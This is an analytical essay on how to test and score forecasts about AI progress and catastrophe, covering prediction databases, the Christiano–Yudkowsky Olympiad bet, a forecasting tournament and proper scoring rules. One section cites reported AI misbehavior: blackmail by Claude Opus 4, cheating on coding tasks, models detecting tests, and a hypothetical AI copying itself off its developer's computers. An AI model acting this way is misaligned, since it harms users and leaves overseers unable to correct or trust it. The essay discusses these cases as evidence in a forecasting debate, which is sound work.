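Skeptics make unfalsifiable claims too. Someone who says "AI has no real understanding" can decide afterwards what counts as "real", even though the claim sounds factual.

The claim that AI systems lack understanding is testable if the skeptic says what a system without understanding can't do, and by when. Kapor did this in his bet with Kurzweil. He thinks hours of questioning will expose a machine that lacks human experience, and he will lose money if one passes as human before the end of 2029. But if a skeptic responds to a system's success by concluding that the task never needed understanding, the claim is no longer testable.

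Chess is the usual example of skeptics changing their test for AI, but it is less one-sided than AI researchers sometimes suggest. According to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes, the field's young founders believed that understanding the essence of great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behavior. The computer that beat the champion could only play chess. People were therefore right to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence, and the optimists had to revise their view as much as anyone. Changing a test is fair if the skeptic admits that the old prediction failed and names the next test before anyone has run it. A skeptic who has done this five times and lost each time should also start to doubt the theory behind the tests.

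Some philosophers hold that no program understands anything, however it behaves. No performance could refute that view, because it is a thesis about what understanding is, and its defenders don't claim otherwise. But then the view can't support a forecast about what machines will do. If behavior is irrelevant to understanding, a machine that understands nothing might still design its own successor and set off the intelligence explosion that Good described.

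Skeptics who gave dates have sometimes done well. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser describes, 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. No such machines existed by 1992 or 2022, the deadlines for the two shorter answers, so the 42% have been right so far. But the survey had only one category for waits longer than 50 years, so a respondent who expected human-level machines in 2030 would have given the same answer as one who expected them in 2500.

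## Distant dates and the search for earlier evidence

In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 32% expected human-level machines in 20 to 50 years. Unless such machines arrived before 1992, nobody could prove those scientists wrong until 2022, by which time most of them had retired or died. Their forecast was falsifiable, but the result came too late to help anyone who had relied on it.

A distant date can protect even an exact forecast in this way. Suppose the forecast about the 500 office assignments had a deadline in 2056 instead of 2031. It would be just as exact, and it could come true in any year before then, but it couldn't fail until 2056. A student choosing a career or a government writing a law has to act long before that, and so must judge the forecast by something other than its result.

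Distant dates also keep the number of graded forecasts small. Someone who publishes one 25-year forecast every year from age 30 to age 65 will have made 36, but only the 11 made by age 40 will have come due. Eleven results are too few for a good test of calibration, especially if they all concern the same event.

### How far ahead people place AI

AI forecasters have a reputation for choosing dates about twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this habit in a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected the predictions from the literature, and 95 of them were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

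Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's date for a group. If a forecaster had dated only superintelligence, or something short of human level, he used that date uncorrected. He also had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

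This coding makes the predictions comparable but, like any list of median dates, it doesn't show how sure the forecasters were.

Armstrong and Sotala labeled 62 predictions expert, and 21 of these (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). (Their abstract gives the range as 15 to 25 years.) They call the expert figure "weak evidence" of a preference for such dates, which seems right. Nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the range, and a cluster of dates isn't proof of a motive, since forecasters who extrapolated the same trend in computing power would also choose similar dates.

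They also found a similar range of distances among 15 predictions that had already failed, and suggested that newer predictions might share the same errors. That comparison is weak because it covers only 15 cases and because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date was fairly close.

A related idea is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of Wired named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, in either direction. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that window, so the result gives the law very little support.

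The most striking claim in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a misread spreadsheet. In a correction for AI Impacts, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

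Armstrong then compared groups of people by occupation:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, with AGI researchers the most optimistic. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years away. This window is about 50% wider than the original one but holds the same share of predictions, 36%, as the original did for experts and non-experts combined. The peak therefore looks lower than it did in 2012, although Grace used an edited version of the database, so the two lists may not match exactly.

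AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015, later updated) also finds weak evidence that forecasters tend to predict AI about 20 years away, and little evidence that bias is the cause. It gives more weight to selection effects. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date, since someone who thinks AI is 200 years away has little reason to write an article about it. A database of published dates would then make AI look closer than most informed people believed, even if every forecaster had been honest.

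AI Impacts also notes that the dates don't always refer to the same event. When an interviewer asked about machines roughly as good as humans, the researcher Pei Wang took this to mean AI that follows roughly the same principles as human thought, while Nils Nilsson proposed asking when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. A database records each answer as a year for "human-level AI".

### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

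A good record of long-range forecasting would let people put some trust in a distant date before it arrives. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such a record among forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few systematic studies and commissioned a follow-up to one, but concluded that learning much of value from any of them was difficult.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that "wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and that the growth of the internet would make the forecast true in a different decade on each reading. Another forecast from that year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program would count.

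Even exact forecasts could be hard to check. A forecaster predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The graders found two sources, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The longer a forecast runs, the more likely it is that nobody still collects the statistic it depends on.

The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody could check their calibration. Muehlhauser usually had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people from the same year, so he couldn't tell whether the forecasts had been difficult.

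The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser can tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever graded them. Where one method seemed to beat another, the studies weren't designed to show why. He also doubts how much they apply to the forecasts his own employer makes when awarding grants, since its staff ask different questions and have different training.

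Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but it mainly covers shorter periods. His study of expert political judgment included questions running up to 25 years, but when he published it in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and most of what he reported as "long-term" covered three to five years. People sometimes cite the study as showing that experts' accuracy falls toward chance within five years. Muehlhauser says the fall was smaller than he had assumed when he first heard that claim.

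So nobody can defend or dismiss a forecast of AGI in 2050 by citing how often long-range forecasts succeed. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce its first results.

### When an early result separates two views

Since people can't wait for the distant result, the obvious remedy is to derive a nearer prediction from the same view. This works only if rival views gave the nearer event different probabilities. For two views A and B, Bayes' rule gives:

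odds of A to B after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose A predicts that AGI will probably arrive by 2045 and B predicts that it won't arrive this century. If both gave a 95% chance to better chatbots next year, the ratio is 1, and better chatbots don't change the odds between A and B, though A's supporters can still say their prediction came true. If B had given only a 50% chance, the ratio would be 1.9, which is modest evidence for A.

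Waiting also provides evidence, but only a little. A forecaster who spreads a 50% chance of AGI evenly over the next twenty years gives an 87.5% chance that it won't arrive in the first five, while a skeptic who rules it out for the whole period gives a 100% chance. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would, after five years without AGI, give the skeptic only about a 53% chance of being right.

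### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky tried this remedy with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected powerful AI to arrive more gradually than he did. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, but had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended.

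Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. An AI built before the contest would have to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such a system. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, with a rule for deciding which problem that was.

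Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% were forecasts of slightly different events, though people usually quote them as forecasts of the same one. Yudkowsky disliked the Grand Challenge's demand that developers release the AI publicly before the contest, so he restated his forecast as a better than 16% chance that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. An AI finished in October 2025 could have met his condition but not Christiano's. Christiano had also revised his forecast. In a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalls having said "<4%" for the end of 2025 before he looked at actual problems and medal cutoffs.

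"At least 16%" is also a hedge, since it's consistent with both 20% and 90%. Christiano therefore invited Yudkowsky to state a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit, and then said he would treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his weblog. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the outcome. The gold medal alone doesn't settle his separate 4% forecast, because the model fell seven points short of full marks, and one whole problem is worth seven points.

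The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally should now move from 50% to 67% in favor of Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favor, and the reader would have moved only to about 52% in favor of Christiano. Christiano measures the credit in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so Yudkowsky gets one bit for a gold and Christiano would have gotten an eighth of a bit for none.

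This evidence, about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, is weaker than a headline such as "Yudkowsky beats Christiano" would suggest. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and Yudkowsky's stated probability was about one in six. The same medal would have favoured Yudkowsky by four to one if Christiano had kept to 4%, and by five to one if Yudkowsky had said 40% against Christiano's 8%. Anyone who began by thinking Yudkowsky's general outlook a hundred times less likely than Christiano's would need seven independent two-to-one results before leaning towards it.

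Christiano at first wrote that if an AI won gold, people who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Even that may be too much, and he withdrew it as advice after a commenter suggested a ratio closer to 1.05. Neither man had thought about the question for long, and Christiano said it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, said that in some years the five easiest problems are of types that a specialized program could solve. An AI might then win gold without much general ability, and Christiano agreed that medals were a noisy measure.

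He did say that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. By writing them down beforehand, he made it much harder to explain the medal away.

Christiano put the chance of a smaller success, a bronze or silver, at perhaps 20%, and said that Yudkowsky would get no credit for one unless he staked a prediction on it too. Yudkowsky gave no number, so when an AI reached the silver standard in July 2024, nobody could calculate a likelihood ratio between their forecasts.

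### Early results from the existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the same idea on many more people. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

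The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concern scores on tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

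| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But they aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models probably drove all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

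The experts' advantage also didn't extend to other subjects. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

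The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters shared a particular view of the long-run risks, which would be a reason to trust that view, but they didn't. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. For now, neither people who fear extinction nor people who dismiss the risk can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

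More results are due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Naming him as the judge avoids the need for an agreed definition. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### Whether predictions of catastrophe make nearer claims

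Early evidence matters most for forecasts of human extinction, because if one came true, nobody would be left to use the result. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make such a forecast in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI trained by methods like today's will develop goals its makers didn't intend, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

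Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, object that a theory about the results of training should make predictions about systems that developers have already trained. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent machines. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events. They say the pair did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that the theory had been compatible with both all along.

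Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of misbehavior, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect this behavior if AIs had alien drives, but not if AIs were easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that these vices are rare and recognizably human. In a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. counters that some AI behavior, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, isn't human at all. S.K. adds that human drives would not be reassuring either, since people have committed genocide.

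Nobody can settle this argument from the six cases, because neither side said beforehand how often an AI with alien drives would misbehave or what would count as alien. Each side can therefore fit the same incident into its own theory.

The disagreement about good behavior is more useful. Barnett and colleagues argue that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, although the theory of catastrophe would most naturally predict such plots. S.K. replies that no known model could survive on its own or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also thinks the most advanced models can probably tell when someone is testing them. If S.K. is right, both the theory of catastrophe and its rival predict mostly good behavior from weak systems, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

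That is a fair defense, but if an observation would favor one theory, its absence has to favor the other. Suppose the probability of serious misbehavior by 2025 was 90% under the theory of catastrophe and 60% under the rival theory (the figures are invented). Misbehavior then favors catastrophe by 1.5 to one, but a clean record would have favored the rival by four to one, since its probability was 40% under the rival and 10% under the theory of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count the six cases as support for their theory and also hold that a clean record would not have counted against it.

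Their theory does explain why early tests might be uninformative. Engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to win, and the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the divide is so sharp. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, when people could watch them resist control and correct the problem. If that stage lasts for years, it will provide evidence. The two sides dispute whether the corrections would still work on an AI that could win.

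The forecast of catastrophe could be true even with few nearer predictions to support it, just as a beginner can expect to lose to Deep Blue without predicting its moves. But the beginner's confidence comes from a long record of strong players beating weak ones, and no such record exists for superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on argument and analogy, which is a reason for less confidence than the title of their book expresses.

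A forecast of safety can be just as hard to test. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe by finding and fixing problems, and they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that this works. But people who expect catastrophe can accept that weak models are becoming easier to control, so this progress does little to show which view is right. And if a model did something alarming next year, an optimist could call it the next problem to fix. When both sides expect much the same events until machines become superhuman, nothing that happens before then can favor either, and the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to both.

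They could get stronger evidence by choosing an event whose probability they disagree about. For example, they could forecast whether, before the end of 2028, an AI system will copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control and keep running there for 30 days. If pessimists gave this a 60% chance and optimists 10%, the result would favor the pessimists by six to one if it happened, and the optimists by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to one, if it didn't. These figures are invented too, but with numbers like them, either outcome would change a reader's view more than the Olympiad gold did.

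## When a wide range or a probability is honest and when it is evasive

Critics often complain that probability forecasts can't be wrong. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 can defend that figure whatever happens. If AGI arrives, the forecaster can say that 30% was a serious chance, and if it doesn't, that they thought this outcome more likely.

A single outcome can't refute a probability unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%, but the forecaster's score still depends on which outcome occurs.

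### What one outcome does to a score

Two scoring rules are common, and a lower score is better under both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In base 2, the score is in bits, the unit Christiano used for the Olympiad bet.

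| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 4.32 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.07 bits | 4.32 bits |

Only a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens, and that score is never good. Under the Brier rule, its penalty is 100 times that of a 95% forecast for an event that happens.

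The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster thought nearly impossible. A Brier score can't exceed 1, so someone who gave the event 0.1% scores 0.998, little worse than someone who gave it 5%. Their logarithmic scores are about 10 bits and 4.3 bits. A forecaster who gave the event 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

"30% by 2030" scores 0.49 on the Brier rule if AGI arrives in time and 0.09 if it doesn't. A rival who said 60% would score 0.16 and 0.36. So AGI would favor the rival, and its absence would favor the forecaster who said 30%. (The gap between their logarithmic scores is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the previous section.)

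### Hedging in the meteorologists' sense

Take again the forecaster who thinks an event 80% likely but is tempted to publish 50%. If *q* is the belief and *p* the published probability, the forecaster's expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term depends only on the belief, so *p* doesn't affect it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. For a forecaster who believes 80%, publishing 80% gives an expected score of 0.16 and publishing 50% gives 0.25, where lower is better. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecast also scores better, at 0.72 bits compared with 1. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is always the single best choice.

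Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. A linear score, for example, is the unsquared gap between the probability and the outcome. The same forecaster would then expect a score of 0.32 from publishing 80% but only 0.20 from publishing 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that a linear score rewards a move to 0% or 100% unless the forecaster's belief is exactly 50%.

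Since a 1967 note by Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein, meteorologists have defined hedging as publishing any probability other than the one the forecaster believes. By this definition, someone who is 80% sure is hedging whether they claim certainty or say 50%. This is almost the reverse of the everyday meaning, but it suits AI forecasts because people have reasons to misreport in both directions. Commentators who get attention for bold claims gain by overstating their confidence, while civil servants who are blamed only for confident mistakes gain by moving their forecasts towards 50%.

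A proper scoring rule removes these temptations only for forecasters who care about their average score, and most AI forecasters aren't in any tournament. A tournament that rewards only the winner brings the temptations back, because exaggerating a forecast raises the chance of finishing first as well as last.

### Five years against forty

People often suspect that a forecaster who gives a wide range of dates is playing safe. To see what the width costs, suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2032, and another gives 90% to the period from 2028 to 2067. Each spreads the 90% evenly over the range and the other 10% evenly over the remaining years up to 2127. The logarithmic rule then grades the probability that each gave to the actual year:

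| AGI arrives in | Five-year range | Forty-year range | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5 bits | 5.5 bits | Narrow, by 3.0 |
| 2045 | 9.9 bits | 5.5 bits | Wide, by 4.4 |
| 2090 | 9.9 bits | 9.2 bits | Wide, by 0.7 |

The narrow forecast gives 18% to each of its five years, eight times what the wide forecast gives each of them. On a logarithmic score, the narrow forecast does three bits better if AGI arrives in 2030, but the wide one does better by more than three bits if AGI arrives in 2045.

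A forecaster who believed the narrow distribution but published the wide one for safety would expect to lose about 2.5 bits, and one who did the reverse, perhaps to sound decisive, would expect to lose about 3.2 bits. So under a proper scoring rule, a wide range is a poor way to protect a score unless the forecaster really is that unsure.

This works only if the forecaster attaches probabilities to the range. "Between 2028 and 2067" has no logarithmic score by itself, so the forecaster faces no penalty for making it wide.

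### How many questions it takes

A single score is weak evidence of skill, and evidence from many scores builds up slowly. Suppose two forecasters answer the same list of independent questions, one giving every event a 10% chance and the other 20%. Each event that happens doubles the odds in favor of the forecaster who said 20%, while each event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in favor of the other by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

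If 10% is right, about eight of the first 80 events should happen. The odds in favor of 10% over 20% would then be 1.125⁷² / 2⁸, or about 19 to one, so reaching odds of twenty to one takes a little over 80 questions on average. Even after 80 questions, luck could still favor the wrong forecaster. In about one run in ten, 12 or more of the events would happen, and the record would at least slightly favor 20%.

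Larger disagreements take fewer questions to settle. If one forecaster says 30%, another says 60%, and 30% is right, about 16 questions are enough. Small probabilities are much harder to tell apart. Distinguishing 1% from 2% to the same standard of evidence would take about 960 questions if 1% is right, and nobody will ever have that many independent results about whether a new technology destroys civilization.

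### Passing tests without knowing anything

Even a long record can mislead a reader who checks only calibration. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third who said 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones would fail a calibration test but score 0.0625, far better than the forecaster who always says 50%.

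Foster and Hart explain this by splitting the Brier score into two parts. The first is the calibration error, the average squared gap between a stated probability and how often it rained on days given that probability. The second is how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast. Knowledge of the weather matters for this second part.

A reader can repair poorly calibrated forecasts. If it has rained every time a forecaster said 75%, the reader can treat the next 75% as 100%. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the past frequency for that forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the original calibration error, regardless of the weather. A reader can't repair the forecasts of someone who says 50% every day, because they don't distinguish one day from another.

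Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in any climate. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster never randomizes, Nature can always make the forecasts miscalibrated, for example by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. Randomizing prevents this. Suppose it has rained too often on the days when the forecaster said 30%, and too seldom on the days when the forecaster said 40%. If the forecaster now says 40%, a rainy day will improve the record for that forecast, and if the forecaster says 30%, a dry day will. Choosing between the two forecasts with a suitably weighted coin keeps the errors small on average.

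The trick requires many repeated questions that are answered quickly, so nobody can use it on the date of AGI. But because the trick works on short-term questions, good calibration on them is weak evidence of insight unless the forecaster also gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't.

*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2011) makes a similar argument about Popper's criterion. In an example from a 2008 working version, Bob claims to know which colors of ball an urn holds, and Alice, who doesn't know, wants to hire him. She follows Popper and pays only for a forecast that rules out at least one color, and she fines Bob if that color is drawn. Suppose there are 20 possible colors, the fee is $10 and the fine is $150. Even if Bob knows nothing, he can profit on average by naming a color at random. Whatever the urn holds, he has a one in 20 chance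 of naming the color that is drawn, so the fine costs him an average of $7.50 and he keeps $2.50. A fine above $200 would deter him, but it would also deter an honest expert who knew that all 20 colors were equally common.

More data doesn't help Alice, even if Bob must keep ruling something out for as long as she watches a coin. He secretly picks a random sequence of ten results and predicts that the first ten tosses won't produce it, then does the same with a random sequence of 11 for the next 11 tosses, and so on. Whatever the tosses turn out to be, the chance that any of his predictions fails is at most 1/1024 + 1/2048 + 1/4096 + ..., which adds up to 1/512. Bob can make this chance as small as he likes by starting with a longer sequence, so no fine is large enough to deter him.

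The result assumes that Alice never stops testing, that Bob can't escape a fine through bankruptcy, and that he judges every plan by its worst possible outcome. These assumptions sound extreme, but they make cheating harder, so Olszewski and Sandroni expect the result to hold under milder conditions too. The assumption that Alice has no opinion about which outcomes are likely limits the result more, because it means she pays the same for any forecast that forbids something. A real reader would not be impressed to hear that a coin won't produce one particular sequence in ten flips. Popper also asked for more than Alice does, since he wanted risky predictions.

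Some tests do screen out ignorant experts. Olszewski and Sandroni describe one based on Popper's white swans, in which Alice tests Bob, who claims to be an expert. She picks a number of years so large that Bob's theory gives less than a 1% chance that the first black swan will appear after at least that many years of only white ones. She fines him if this happens. An expert with the right theory therefore has less than a 1% chance of being fined. If Bob is ignorant, he can't protect himself by choosing a theory at random, because a black swan that appears late enough would contradict nearly every theory he might have picked. However, the test exposes him only in the unusual case where a black swan appears after a very long run of white ones.

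Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, find that any test an ignorant forecaster can't pass has to use what the forecaster would predict given data nobody has yet. Someone forecasting AI would therefore have to say in advance how certain events would change the forecast, as Christiano did when he wrote down how an Olympiad gold would change his probabilities.

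Later papers show how much the result depends on what experts can do. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that falsifiability can identify worthless theories after all if an informed expert can learn more. *Claim Validation* (2014) considers experts who may doubt any general claim, however strong the evidence. They can avoid rejection indefinitely, but testers can catch them if the rules require experts to accept well-supported claims. The same rule would help catch a skeptic who treats every new AI success as a special case.

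### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have broad AI timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecasts "transformative AI", loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives it an 80% chance of arriving between three and 100 years from now.

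One of Ord's reasons for a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who is sure of a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, but when two such people disagree, each should expect to be the mistaken one about half the time. His other reason is that experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. Ord reports that Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

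Ord suggests that it is reasonable to average the distributions of three experts who disagree, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, and scoring supports him to some extent. An equal average gives every year at least a third of the probability that any one of them gave it, so its logarithmic score can't be more than log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, worse than the best expert's. Picking one expert who turns out to be wrong could give a much worse score. The average makes sense only if all three are forecasting the same event. These three were, since each had forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

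Ord also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse. If experts say a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, a mayor can't justify planning as though it won't erupt by pointing out that their estimate allows for that.

Readers of his essay raised several objections:

- One accepted broad timelines but thought people should still work mainly on the early dates, when the world will be less prepared and their efforts will matter more. This is a disagreement about what to do rather than about the forecast.
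- Another objected that Ord's examples of transformative change, such as AI that could take over or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, could come years apart, and that people would argue about whether each had happened. Ord agreed that they were vague but knew of no exact definition that served his purpose. With "99% of remote jobs", he said, the date might depend on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which isn't what matters.
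- A third asked how to explain a distribution to friends who don't think in probabilities. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" transformative AI before 2030 and think it will "probably" come before 2040.

The second objection is the most serious, since a probability distribution shows how unsure Ord is about the date but doesn't define the event he is forecasting. His answer to the third gives up much of his forecast's precision. "Can't rule out" could mean 2% or 20%, whereas his forecast gives a one-in-five chance within five years, which most people can understand. Another commenter proposed giving three dates, for the 25%, 50% and 75% points, much as American colleges report admitted students' test scores.

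The reader who favored early dates hedged in Murphy and Epstein's sense, but was unusually open about it. This reader gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, but explained that these numbers leaned toward a personal view and that taking other people's opinions into account made the distribution a bit wider and the median later. The reader did this to keep people from copying one another's numbers and mistaking the result for independent agreement. This hedging deceives nobody because the reader disclosed it.

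### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to publishing estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity for governments to use, calling the practice speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". According to Hickman's (2024) summary in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, they argue that forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events shouldn't inform policy unless they concern purely physical systems.

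An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Neither method is available for AI, so a figure such as 5% is someone's judgment expressed as a number. The earlier arithmetic also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If it takes about 960 questions to tell 1% from 2%, no forecaster can build a track record for estimating extinction risk.

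The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), answered that critics of these estimates misunderstand Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and so doesn't need past frequencies. That is a fair defense of stating a number, but it doesn't show that a government should rely on it. Two people can coherently hold beliefs of 0.1% and 50%, and a minister can't decide which of them to trust from the theory alone.

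Hickman, who discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people track who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they can complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. This works well for questions that have answers within a few years, but doing well on those questions doesn't establish that someone judges extinction risk well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

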